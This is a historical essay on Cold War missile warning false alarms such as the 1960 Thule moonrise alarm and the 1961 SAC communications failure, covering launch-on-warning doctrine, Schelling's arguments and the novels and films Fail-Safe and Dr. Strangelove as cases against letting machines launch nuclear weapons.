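# False alarms in missile warning systems and the case against letting machines launch nuclear weapons

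## How missile warning works and what launch on warning means

A missile early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects ballistic missiles in flight and reports them to the people who control a country's nuclear forces. The United States and the Soviet Union each built one during the Cold War, and both systems have reported attacks that were not happening. In 1960, echoes from the moon caused a new American radar in Greenland to report a missile attack. Computers in Colorado produced false reports in 1979 and 1980, and Soviet satellites did so in 1983. Nobody launched a nuclear weapon in response to any of these reports. People have cited them ever since in arguments over how far nuclear forces should depend on machines and how quickly those forces should be able to act.

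### From satellite to president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the American system worked at the time. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater had investigated a series of false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Satellites detected the strong infrared radiation from a rising missile's motor, and the system compared its signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then tracked the missile or its warhead, but only after it had climbed into their beams. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a group of large northern radars whose first site was in Greenland, covered missiles from Soviet territory. Newer radars called PAVE PAWS covered the waters off the east and west coasts, where Soviet submarines might fire.

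Data from BMEWS went only to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed the data and passed the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's main centre, its reserve centre in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars fed all four posts directly. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays of a submarine-missile attack, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD.

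Possible attacks were assessed in up to three levels of conference, and no weapon left the ground at any of them. When the data looked threatening or odd, duty officers at the four posts joined a routine conference call, the missile display conference. If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference followed. It brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could order first precautions. Only the last level, the missile attack conference, brought in the president. As of October 1980, no one had convened one for a suspected attack. The Joint Chiefs staged one as an exercise for Jimmy Carter, which records published by the National Security Archive, a non-governmental research group in Washington, describe as the first such simulation to involve a president.

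### How much time there is

A Soviet land-based missile took about half an hour to reach the missile fields of the central United States. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 study for Congress on ways to protect a new American missile, put the flight time of Soviet submarine missiles at 5 to 10 minutes to coastal targets such as Washington and 8 to 15 minutes to the interior.

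Warning time depended on the sensor. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives about 15 minutes for the BMEWS radars and 25 to 30 for the infrared satellites that entered service in the early 1970s. An early radar system facing the sea gave three to seven minutes' warning of submarine-launched missiles.

The time left for a decision is shorter than those figures, because other steps must also happen before a missile can leave its silo. The Office of Technology Assessment described a hypothetical attack on American silos, assuming better equipment than the country then had. Satellites count the launches almost at once. By the fifth minute they show roughly which part of the country is the target, and by the tenth the president is on the phone. Around the fifteenth minute, radars and other sensors predict where the warheads will fall, which is the first good evidence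 of what kind of attack it is. If the president gives the order at the twentieth minute, the American missiles leave before the warheads land at the thirtieth. A president who waits for the radar predictions has 5 to 10 minutes left to decide. Across all the cases it considered, the Office estimated that the time for a decision would range from zero to 20 minutes.

Estimates of how long a launch would take varied widely, and every minute the crews needed left the president less time to decide. A study by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, among the documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed launch crews 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out an order. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s and later a persistent critic of launch on warning, told the Archive that this would take three minutes at most. A 1975 report from the RAND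 Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, estimated about seven minutes from the president's decision to missiles at high altitude.

In 1961 Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, assured a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, assemble the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch the bombers on alert along with some of the missiles. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, doubts that the liquid-fuelled missiles of the time could have been launched that quickly. Twenty years after McNamara's assurance, a Pentagon study examined an attack that opened with submarine missiles against command posts and communications. It found that 3.5 minutes would be available to respond, and that no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to do so.

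### Why a sensitive system raises false alarms

A sensor measures something continuous, such as the brightness of a patch of infrared light, and the system must turn that measurement into a yes or a no by comparing it with a threshold that someone has chosen. If the threshold is high, the system may miss a real missile whose signal is faint. Lowering it catches the faint missile but also causes false alarms, because natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same in infrared. Hart and Goldwater described the balance as a continuing problem, and the designers favored sensitivity because missing an attack seemed the worse mistake. Better sensors reduce the trade-off but do not eliminate it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, beyond a certain point, efforts to reduce the chance of launching on a false alarm could increase the chance of failing to launch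 under a real attack.

Because real attacks are so rare, most alarms can be false even when the warning system is reliable. In 1969 a White House analyst, Lawrence Lynn, reported that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, whereas the coming satellites might produce only one false alarm a year. Suppose the satellites achieved that rate and never missed a real attack, and that a real attack came once a century. The century would then contain 101 alarms, 100 of them false, and an officer looking at any one of them should put the chance that it was real at about one per cent. In a severe crisis an attack is more likely, so the same alarm deserves more belief, but a false alarm would still look the same as a real one.

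The engineers' main protection against false alarms was dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor relying on different physics must both detect an attack before a warning is treated as real. Infrared satellites and radars work well together because whatever fools a heat sensor is unlikely to return a radar echo from the right place a few minutes later. If two systems each gave one false ten-minute alarm a year, and the causes were independent, their false alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. McDonnell Douglas reasoned along these lines when it called the probability of matching false alarms "infinitesimal", though the National Security Archive notes that later analysts were less certain.

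They had reason for doubt, because the arithmetic covers only the sensors. A fault can also enter further down the chain, in the computers that combine the data or the lines that carry the results, and there it can imitate a report that both kinds of sensor have confirmed. An officer with a direct display from the sensors can still notice that they show nothing, so some of the protection the rule is meant to give comes from a person comparing screens. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that electronic faults tend to be random and seldom resemble a sensible Soviet attack, but human errors can be highly structured. For example, someone could load the wrong tape into a computer and start a simulated attack, which would look plausible because it was designed to. The Office thought the risk was greatest when an error of that sort was combined with a machine's poor ability to correct it,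 and saw no way to set a limit on how often that might happen.

Dual phenomenology also takes time. The second sensor detects a land-based missile well after the first, so waiting for confirmation uses up minutes of a half-hour flight.

### Four ways to respond to a warning

What a false alarm can do depends on what a government has arranged to do with a warning. Four arrangements recur in the literature.

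| Arrangement | Who gives the order | On what evidence | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding out an attack | The president or a successor | Nuclear explosions and the damage from them | Hours or more, if leaders and communications survive |
| Launch under attack, strict sense | The president or a successor | Sensor reports plus confirmed nuclear explosions | Minutes, between the first explosions and the arrival of warheads aimed at the silos |
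| Launch on warning | The president or a successor | Sensor reports alone | About 20 minutes at most, possibly none |
| Machine launch authority | Nobody at the time; people write the rules beforehand | Sensor data that match those rules | None |

Launch on warning is attractive because missiles in silos are at fixed locations. If they leave before the enemy's warheads arrive, the warheads strike empty silos, and an enemy who expects this has less reason to attack. Submarines at sea are hard to find and can wait. The physicist Ashton Carter (1985) pointed out in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* that they need neither rapid communications nor reliable warning to do their job. A country that is content to retaliate mainly with submarines can therefore ride out an attack, while one that insists on saving its silo-based missiles is under pressure to act on warning.

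The term "launch under attack" is used inconsistently. In the strict sense, it requires proof that warheads have exploded. Such proof could arrive while the silos were still intact, because submarine missiles could land 10 to 20 minutes before the more accurate land-based ones. White House planners favoured something of this kind in 1960, when they asked for an alarm system that would give "positive information of actual missile hits". But the Joint Chiefs later defined launch under attack as a launch after warning and before the first impact, which is the same as launch on warning. The Office of Technology Assessment also used the phrase loosely, so a reader has to check whether the term, as used in a given document, requires a detonation before launch.

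Launch on warning still requires a person to give the order, which seems to separate it clearly from giving a machine the authority to launch. The United States never gave a machine that authority, but some designs fall between the two. The Office considered letting a president choose responses in advance, which the crews of airborne command posts would carry out unless he intervened. The instructions could be in code so that the crews would not know what they were executing. The Office also mentioned that the whole set of responses could be "wired into" the missile force. Under such a scheme, a president would have made a decision, but months earlier and about a hypothetical attack. The Soviet system Perimeter, from the 1980s, was semi-automatic in a different way. If contact with the leadership had ceased and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could send the launch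 orders.

Critics have sometimes conflated launch by machines with launch ordered by a president after a warning. *Launch On Warning*, an article from the activist group Science for the People, said the scheme would leave the decision "entirely to machines", and in the next sentence described a version in which the president answers yes or no. The confusion is understandable, because a yes or no after a few minutes' briefing may not feel like much of a human decision. But the distinction affects what a false alarm is evidence for. If a person recognised the alarm as false in time, that is evidence against removing the person, but it does not by itself show that the person had too little time.

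### Bombers come back and missiles do not

In the 1950s, when bombers carried most of the American nuclear force, acting on a warning was less dangerous. Under a procedure called Positive Control, which President Eisenhower approved in 1958, bombers could take off on warning and circle at set points near the Arctic until they received an order to attack or return. In the later version, as Ashton Carter describes it, crews who heard nothing would automatically fly back to base. A false alarm would then waste fuel and frighten the people involved, with some risk that the other side would notice the bombers and react.

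A ballistic missile allows no such interval. Burr notes that Positive Control could not apply to missiles, because nobody could recall one after launch. The Minuteman, which SAC began to deploy in 1962, used solid fuel and could launch within seconds, while older missiles could need up to 15 minutes. That delay had been an accidental safeguard. The planners of 1960 had already thought it "questionable" that American doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's information alone. One suggested remedy was a device to disarm missiles in flight, which would have given them an option similar to recalling bombers.

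This difference explains why the same alarm could seem harmless to one observer and terrifying to another. When false data reached SAC in June 1980, bomber crews started their engines and later shut them down. Hart and Goldwater called this prudent, since bombers have only minutes to get away and many more decisions were needed before they could attack. A missile crew could save its missile only by launching it, so acting on a false alarm would have meant starting a war.

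People have used the alarms to argue that machines must not decide whether to launch, and that people must not be forced to decide within minutes on the basis of a machine's warning. Hart and Goldwater gave the official version of the first claim when they wrote that only trained people could direct any action in response to the warning system. On the second, a 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a president could decide that fast but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, called launch on warning infeasible and unsafe because of the limits of the command and warning systems behind it. Successive American administrations have accepted the first claim and rejected the second, leaving the decision to the president and keeping the option of a prompt launch.

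## Accidental-war studies and the moonrise alarm, 1958–1962

Analysts had been studying accidental nuclear war for about two years when the moon set off the alarm at Thule, Greenland, in October 1960. The earliest work concerned the weapons rather than the warning system. Fred Iklé's *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), written at the RAND Corporation, proposed locks on the weapons, and sensors that would stop a warhead from firing without a sign that someone had authorised its use. A former RAND analyst, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, recalled that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that one airman with access to a weapon might have set it off alone. The later argument over false alarms was mostly about the opposite safeguard, keeping people in place to restrain the machines.

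His RAND colleague Albert Wohlstetter (1958) discussed accidental war in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, as part of a wider study of whether American forces could survive a surprise attack. In Britain the worry was about radar. The government planned a BMEWS station at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, and in March 1960 the Labour MP Tom Driberg moved a motion against it, printed in Hansard, Parliament's official record, under the title *Ballistic missile early warning station*. Driberg cited eminent scientists who doubted that any radar could identify ballistic missiles with certainty, and concluded that the station would make war by error more likely. He also did not believe that ministers could consult one another in as little as four minutes while the bombers were already leaving.

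The Mershon Center at Ohio State University also produced a report on accidental war in 1960, published as the book *Accidental war* in 1962. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a founder of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, wrote the introduction. Perkins (2014) writes in *Accidental Nuclear War and Russell's “Early Warning”* that Russell drew on the report's many examples in his disputes with American critics. In *Civil disobedience*, Russell (1961) had already told "optimists" to read the report and argued that the danger justified breaking the law to make the public pay attention. He also cited a forecast by the writer C. P. Snow, who called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. No nuclear weapon exploded in war or by accident during those ten years.

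### Schelling's case for forces that can wait

The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that people had spent too much effort imagining accidents and too little asking how an accident would lead to war. The article appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1960, a month before the moonrise alarm, and the Air Force Association's magazine reprinted it that December. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen is harmless until somebody decides to act on it, so the remedy must include changing the situation in which that person decides.

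In Schelling's account, the advantage of striking first makes the situation dangerous. A leader who saw an alarm could wait for better evidence if an hour's delay did no harm, but when delay could mean losing the whole retaliatory force, the leader is under intense pressure to act and knows that the adversary is too. Each may then attack mainly out of fear that the other is about to.

The choice can be expressed in simple algebra, though Schelling did not do so. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *L* the loss from waiting if it is genuine, and *W* the loss from launching if it is false. Launching has the lower expected loss only when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or when *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *L*). Better sensors improve the estimate of *p* but do not change this threshold. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If most of the force would survive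 an attack, so that *L* is only a hundredth of *W*, it rises to about 99 per cent, and a leader should demand correspondingly stronger proof before launching.

Schelling described two ways to protect a retaliatory force from surprise attack. One is to prevent the surprise, with radars, infrared satellites and alarms that report nuclear explosions. The other is to build forces that would survive the attack, such as missiles in hardened silos or on submarines, and bombers kept in the air. Each can partly replace the other, and they compete for the same money. But a country whose force relies on warning faces what Schelling called an "awful choice" whenever a warning comes. It can launch and perhaps start a war by mistake, or wait and perhaps lose the means to retaliate. He added that even the finest technology would not help if the person in charge proved "too indecisive, or too wise, to act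 with the alacrity of an electronic computer".

That remark addresses the basis of the case for machine launch authority. Human hesitation is a defect, and there is a reason to engineer it out, if a force must launch within minutes, but it does little harm if the force can wait. An adversary that knows the United States can wait also has less reason to fear a hasty American attack, and so less reason to launch in a panic of its own.

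The argument did not fit the usual sides in the arms debate. Many people wanted fewer weapons because fewer weapons would have fewer accidents, but Schelling replied that a small, vulnerable force could make both countries more nervous, and that safety measures cost money. He distinguished a system prone to accidents from one prone to accidental war, using bombers on continuous airborne alert as his example. Even if these flights caused more accidents, they might reduce the danger of war, because bombers already in the air would not need to react to an ambiguous alarm.

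Perkins lists a B-52 that broke up over North Carolina in January 1961 with two hydrogen bombs aboard, one of which went through two of its three safety mechanisms. Another B-52 crashed near Thule in 1968 while keeping watch over the early-warning station, and scattered plutonium over three square miles. Neither crash led to a war, which fits Schelling's distinction, but they show that a force able to wait could still be seriously dangerous in other ways.

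American planners expected for a time that survivable missiles would make warning less important. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a secret history that the secretary of defense commissioned in 1974, is the best account. According to this history, officials in the early 1960s apparently regarded the bombers' 15-minute ground alert as a stopgap until Polaris submarines and Minuteman missiles, which could ride out an attack, took over. But bombers still made up more than a third of the strategic delivery systems in 1968. The Joint Chiefs also argued that warning gave leaders time to choose a response, whether or not it helped the forces survive. Schelling's remedy reduced the need to act on a warning quickly, but nobody in authority took it as a reason to give up warning.

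### The moonrise of 5 October 1960

In November 1957, the Air Force required that BMEWS reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. The moon is not in Thomas Ray's summary of those requirements in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, written for the Air Defense Command.

The Thule station began limited operation at the start of October 1960. Each of its four fixed radars had a reflector larger than a football field and swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile rising from the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer could use the data to estimate its path and predict where it would land. Construction of the station's tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms, began that October and took until July 1961. RCA, the contractor running the site, still had to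 finish calibrating and testing it, and the Air Force did not declare the station fit for automatic operation until 30 January 1961.

According to Ray, the rising moon entered the lower fan on 5 October and triggered alarm level five, then the highest, at NORAD's operations centre in Colorado. Twenty minutes later, the system reported a penetration of the upper fan. At a distance of 4,000 kilometres, the gap between the fans was about 240 kilometres wide, and a missile would have crossed it in a minute or two. No predictions of impact followed, and NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues report that SAC did the same.

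The error came from the way a radar measures distance. It sends out a pulse of radio energy and times the echo. The pulse travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so an object 4,000 kilometres away returns an echo in about 27 milliseconds, while the moon, roughly 384,000 kilometres away, returns one in about 2.6 seconds. A radar watching for missiles sends many more pulses in those 2.6 seconds, all much alike. If the equipment matches each echo to the latest pulse, it will time a late echo from the wrong pulse.

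Suppose the radar sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds, so that echoes from up to 6,000 kilometres away return before the next pulse. An echo from the moon returns after 2.587 seconds. By then the radar has sent 64 more pulses, the last of them 27 milliseconds earlier. If the echo is timed from that last pulse, the moon appears to be about 4,000 kilometres away. In general the apparent distance is *c*(*t* − *nT*)/2, where *c* is the speed of light, *t* the true delay, *T* the interval between pulses and *n* the number of later pulses sent before the echo arrives. The radar had detected a real object and measured its direction correctly, but gave the wrong distance.

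Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes, credits him with the diagnosis. Someone telephoned him at home in New Jersey and described the signals, and he realised that they were echoes from the moon. Engineers then changed the system to keep such echoes out of the computer, a form of filtering that Wainstein and colleagues call "gating".

The official accounts of the moonrise alarm support a narrower claim than the common story that human judgement overruled a machine. The alarm reached level five, the highest, but the system gave no predicted points of impact, and that gave the staff a reason for doubt. A machine authorised to launch at level five would have launched, but one that also required a predicted impact point would have done nothing, just as the staff did. The case is therefore evidence against an automatic rule based on the alarm level alone. It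 is weaker evidence against a better rule, although designers who had overlooked the moon might not have written one.

More false alarms followed. Vehicles near the reflectors and test equipment inside the station caused electrical interference, which appeared in only one fan and raised little concern. Satellites and their fragments were harder to deal with because they set off alarms in both fans, at Thule and at the second station, in Alaska, until a modification in July 1961. Engineers found and removed each cause only after it had produced alarms. David Wright, in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015), takes this as the real lesson of the moonrise alarm, since nobody had considered the moon during the design and the problem was discovered only once the system was in use. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had made the moonrise a standard example of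 that point in the 1980s. This argument is stronger than the claim that the world nearly ended in October 1960, and it does not depend on any of the disputed details.

### How the story grew

The alarm became public within eight weeks, through an argument over American bases in Britain. Hansard (1960) records Stephen Swingler and Judith Hart asking the prime minister on 29 November about an alert of American forces on British soil. Hart blamed mistakes in the radar aerials and computers at Thule. On 15 December, Konni Zilliacus named the moon as the cause, and Harold Macmillan replied that neither British forces nor American forces in Britain had gone on alert (Hansard, 1960). Newspapers were by then carrying the story, and *Reader's Digest* retold it in 1961. Russell wrote to *The Guardian* on 24 December, and the paper published the letter as *Mistaken Identity at Thule*. The following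 February he wrote that flights of geese had repeatedly been mistaken for Russian missiles, as had the moon "at least once", and that the various causes of unintended war had several times "very nearly resulted in disaster". He was right about the moon, but the official accounts do not support his claim of near-disaster, at least for that alarm.

Later accounts disagree about how many missiles the false signal showed. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a *Washington Star* report, gives one, Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives dozens, and Commonplace Facts (2025), a popular blog, gives nearly a thousand. Neither official history gives a number, and neither includes the figure of 99.9 per cent certainty that Wright repeats. Someone may have meant that figure as an explanation of alarm level five. The closest figure in Ray is a 99 per cent chance of detecting a missile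 raid once the full set of radars was in place, which is different from the probability that an alarm means a real attack.

*Brightness Falls from the Air*, an essay on faulty software, has the fullest version of the legend. In it, visiting business people watch five warning lights come on one after another in NORAD's headquarters under Cheyenne Mountain, then spend 20 terrified minutes in a side office. In 1960, NORAD's operations centre was actually at Ent Air Force Base, in what Ray describes as a windowless three-storey building. The mistake does not rule out visitors, but neither official account mentions any. The five lights match Ray's five alarm levels, and the 20 minutes may be a distorted memory of the time the moon took to climb from one fan to the other.

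According to the same essay, an iceberg had cut the cable from Thule, so the station could not warn Colorado of its fault. This is possible, but the main cable carried both voice messages and radar data, so a cut before the alarm would probably have stopped the alarm too. A 1973 book quoted by Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace archive, adds that missiles were fuelled and fingers were on buttons. It also mistakenly calls the radar White Alice, which was a communications network in Alaska.

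The role of Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, has better support. In March 1961, five months after the alarm, Fenner Brockway told the Commons that the world had been "very fortunate" to have him there (Hansard, 1961). It is harder to confirm that Slemon asked where Khrushchev was. The question would have been sensible, because the Soviet leader was in New York for the United Nations and his own missiles would have put him in danger. Commonplace Facts tells the story, but a blog post written 65 years later is weak evidence, and neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues mention the exchange.

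The official accounts also call for caution. Wainstein and colleagues relied partly on the services' own histories, so their account may not independently confirm Ray's. Both works were secret, so they were probably not written to calm the public, but they record what NORAD decided and leave out the mood in the room. Wright notes that some versions describe a calm check of the system and others a sense of panic. Both could be true. It remains uncertain how far SAC prepared its bombers. *Time* describes them as poised on the runways, but the official histories mention no such order.

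### The silence of 24 November 1961

A year later SAC did send its bombers to the runways, though this time no sensor had reported a missile. At about five in the morning in Omaha, with the Berlin crisis still unresolved, a signal board at SAC headquarters indicated that something had gone wrong with BMEWS. Fryklund, who broke the story on 1 April 1962, explained that the officers were alarmed because an enemy might well begin an attack by destroying the radars. When the officers tried to check with Colorado Springs, they found the lines dead.

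Either an attack had begun or the equipment had failed, and neither seemed likely. Intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations for an attack, and the circuits had enough backups that in theory they could not all fail together. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered the alert bombers to taxi out and prepare for take-off. Communications came back after just over four minutes, and it was soon clear that the radars and Colorado Springs were unharmed. The bombers kept moving as a precaution, and 12½ minutes after Power's order half of SAC's bomber force was waiting on the runways.

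Investigators traced the failure to a design mistake. The duplicate lines all ran through a single point, where the trouble occurred. Duplicate lines, like the two kinds of sensor in dual phenomenology, give full protection only if they fail independently, and a shared point can remove most of that protection. SAC was also poorly equipped to tell a fault from an attack, because Air Force headquarters had earlier rejected a plan to send it missile data directly from Thule.

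Accounts differ on how the alert ended. In Fryklund's, it ended when the lines were restored. Perkins, summarising Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, writes that a faulty telephone switch caused the break and that B-52s on airborne alert near Thule reported no sign of an attack. If so, the flights that Schelling had defended as a way to wait out an alarm also provided the evidence that this one was false.

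The Pentagon presented the episode as a success. It said that Power had used his professional judgement and that the bombers would have turned back without a further order, which left at least two hours to check before any final decision. It added that SAC had learned its alert force could meet its 15-minute target with time to spare. Officials had kept the story secret partly because they feared the public would think, wrongly in their view, that an error had taken the country to the brink of war. Most of their defence relied on the bombers' ability to come back. Power said that only the president could start a missile countdown, and that he had not alerted the president because he suspected a signal failure.

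Goldstein and Miller opened their New Left Review article on accidental war with the November alert and used it to argue against deterrence as a whole. They argued that deterrence needs almost foolproof control of the weapons for as long as it lasts, and that no control system can anticipate every failure or human error. They expected the probability of accidental war to rise as fast as the arsenals did, but conceded that nobody could quantify it. Schelling had already given a reason to doubt that link, arguing that the pressure to launch quickly depends on the missiles' vulnerability as well as their number. His argument does not refute their other point, that people may misjudge a situation even when they have time to think.

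In the British Parliament, the main issue was who had the right to put American bases in Britain on alert. In May 1961 the defence minister, Harold Watkinson, had refused an inquiry into accidental war, and Hansard (1961) records his assurance that the government took "the most stringent precautions". By April 1962, MPs were citing the moonrise and the November breakdown together as reasons to stop the United States from alerting these bases without consulting the British government (Hansard 1962). Their question treated the moonrise as one such alert, although Macmillan had denied this 16 months earlier. They had a stronger case with the November breakdown, because Power's order had gone to SAC bases all over the world.

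## Fail-Safe, Dr. Strangelove and their critics, 1962–1965

*Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by the American political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, brought the idea of accidental war to a wide public. It had sold 280,000 copies, and its film rights had just gone for $500,000, when Time's *Opinion Fact Fiction* attacked it. Sidney Lumet's film of the book came out in 1964, some months after Stanley Kubrick's comedy *Dr. Strangelove*. In both stories, American bombers set off to attack the Soviet Union without the president's order, and nobody manages to recall them all. The stories were similar enough that Kubrick and Peter George, whose novel *Red Alert* Kubrick had adapted, sued Burdick and Wheeler for copyright infringement. The parties settled out of court.

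### A blown condenser and a mad general

The novel Fail-Safe is set in 1967. American air defence screens show an unidentified object near Greenland, and SAC sends bombers to their fail-safe points, which they may not pass without a further order. The object turns out to be an airliner off course, and most of the bombers go home. But a condenser, a small electrical component, has blown in one of six machines at SAC's headquarters in Omaha. The fault lights a red signal on a box in a squadron commander's cockpit. The code on the box matches the secret codes that the pilots carry, so six bombers fly on towards Moscow. The president telephones Khrushchev and promises to destroy New York to prove that the attack is a mistake. Both cities are destroyed, and the war goes no further.

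The false alarm does little harm in this plot because people identify the airliner in time. The disaster comes from a false order, which bypasses the people who decide rather than misleading them as a false warning would. A safeguard against one may not prevent the other. Much of the dispute over the book went wrong because few people distinguished between the two.

In Lumet's film, a malfunctioning transmitter sends the attack message. A visiting congressman has already complained that machines have been given too much power. "They take over, they start creating situations," he says in a line quoted in Frame Rated's *Fail Safe (1964)*. *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)*, which compares the two films, argues that Lumet mainly objects to computers acting too fast for anyone to check them. It also describes the bomber crews as an extension of the faulty equipment. The pilot's wife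 begs him over the radio to turn back, but he flies on because his orders leave him no room to judge whether she might be right. People stand between the fault and the bomb, but SAC has trained them to trust an authenticated message above everything else.

At the end of the film, the Soviet premier says that no human being did wrong. The president disagrees, and The Criterion Collection's *Fail Safe* quotes him as saying, "We let our machines get out of hand."

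In *Dr. Strangelove*, by Kubrick, Southern and George, the war starts with a person. General Jack Ripper, who believes that Communists are corrupting America's "precious bodily fluids", sends 34 B-52s to attack under Plan R. This emergency plan lets a lower commander order retaliation if a surprise attack has broken the chain of command above him. It was meant to persuade the Soviet Union that destroying Washington would not prevent a reply. Once the crews have the order, they switch their radios to the CRM 114, a device that guards against fake enemy instructions by blocking every message without a secret three-letter prefix. Only Ripper knows the prefix. The Pentagon starts trying all 17,000 or so combinations, which will take two and a half days at roughly 12 seconds each, but it has time to try only 90 before the bombers enter Soviet radar cover in about 18 minutes.

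General Turgidson tells the president that "the human element seems to have failed us here." Plan R and the CRM 114 work as their designers intended, but Ripper can start a war because they guard against Soviet tricks and not against him.

In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has secretly built a doomsday device that will go off by itself if nuclear weapons strike the country, and nobody can turn it off. The reasoning behind it is a recognisable parody of deterrence. An attacker might hope that a human leader would lose his nerve, but can't hope for that from a device. The device deters only those who know it exists, and the Soviet government has not yet announced it. According to a review that Rosenbaum quotes in *Doctor Kubrick*, the Americans recall or the Russians destroy every bomber but one, which drops its bomb and sets off the device.

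*Fail-Safe* is the story with the faulty electronics, but *Dr. Strangelove* has the better argument against machine launch authority. In *Fail-Safe* the Soviet leader loses Moscow and chooses not to retaliate, and that choice saves everybody outside the two cities. An automatic device in his place would have answered the first bomb with everything it had. In Kubrick's film the two governments also talk by telephone and also come to believe that the attack is unauthorised, and it does them no good, because the device was built so that nothing they learn can affect it. (The Soviet Union did later build a semi-automatic system, though a few officers kept the last step.)

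### Is accidental war mathematically certain?

In the preface to *Fail-Safe*, Burdick and Wheeler wrote that experts largely agreed that accidental war was possible, and that its probability rose as the combination of people and machines became more complex. They added that the accident might not happen in the way they described, but "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur".

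The claim can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that an accidental nuclear war starts in any one year. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one such war in *n* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 per cent, this comes to about 39 per cent over 50 years, 63 per cent over 100 and more than 99 per cent over 500. A smaller *p* takes longer, but the total still approaches certainty for any fixed *p* above zero, which is why the argument seems so hard to escape.

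The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on *p* staying fixed. Suppose that *p* is 1 per cent a year for the first decade and that engineers and governments learn enough to halve it in each decade after that. The probability of an accidental war over the whole of the future is then about 18 per cent. In general, war becomes certain only if the sum of the yearly probabilities over all future years grows without limit. Some learning of this kind had already taken place at Thule, where engineers stopped the radar from reporting the moon after it had done so. Burdick and Wheeler could answer that new equipment brings new faults, and that *p* might rise as easily as fall. That is possible too, but it is a claim about engineering and politics, which the laws of probability do not settle.

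Burdick seems to have partly accepted this. When the editor Norman Cousins asked him whether such an accident could happen, he said he believed it "inevitable under the present circumstances". With that condition, the claim is much easier to defend, because it amounts to saying that the circumstances ought to change.

The formula also treats the years as independent, which would be reasonable if *p* were known, but nobody knew it. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 2 per cent a year and that it is practically nil. The average risk in the first year is still 1 per cent. Over 100 years, however, the risk is 43 per cent rather than the 63 per cent the formula gives, and it never passes 50 per cent over any period, because in half of the possible cases there is practically no risk. Each year without an accident also gives this observer a reason to lean towards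 the lower figure.

Wolk, a historian at SAC headquarters who wrote under his own name in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue*, put the danger of accidental war at an "almost zero chance". He pointed out that deterrence had prevented an all-out attack for 17 years, and thought it hard to argue with "unvarnished success". But if the risk of accidental war had been 1 per cent a year, the probability of avoiding one for 17 years would still have been 84 per cent, and at 5 per cent a year it would have been 42 per cent. The record in 1963 was about what either side would have expected, so neither could use it to prove the other wrong.

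Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental war* describes a similar disagreement about the weapons themselves. Some readers of the news were satisfied with the armed services' fail-safe techniques, while others pointed to 50 known weapons failures. None of the failures had produced a nuclear explosion, so people could read them as proof that the safeguards worked or as occasions when they might not have.

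The total risk also depends on how long the balance of terror lasts. The philosopher Sidney Hook, soon to be the novel's best-known critic, supported deterrence and opposed unilateral disarmament. Hook (1962) thought that the balance of terror might continue "for some time", until the great powers agreed on disarmament with proper controls. If that had taken 30 years, a risk of 1 per cent a year would have added up to 26 per cent. This is well short of inevitable but still alarming, and a defender of deterrence would have had to argue that *p* was far smaller than 1 per cent.

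### Positive control and Hook's rebuttal

Hook, who taught at New York University, reviewed the novel for the *New Leader*, a political magazine, and then expanded the review into a pamphlet, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963). He called the book "intellectually scandalous" and "morally objectionable". His main objection, as his colleague Kenneth Stern summarized it, was that the novel spread the idea that a plane might start an accidental war for lack of a safety precaution that American strategy in fact included.

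The precaution was positive control, under which SAC bombers returned home if they received no message. Time's *Fail Safe* traces the idea to a principle that engineers had applied to aircraft and dangerous machinery for decades. They assumed that any device that can fail will fail, and designed it so that the failure would do little or no harm. On American railways, for example, the driver had to keep pressing a pedal or lever, and the train braked automatically if he died at the controls and the pressure stopped. Bomber crews also could not arm their weapons without a coded follow-up message.

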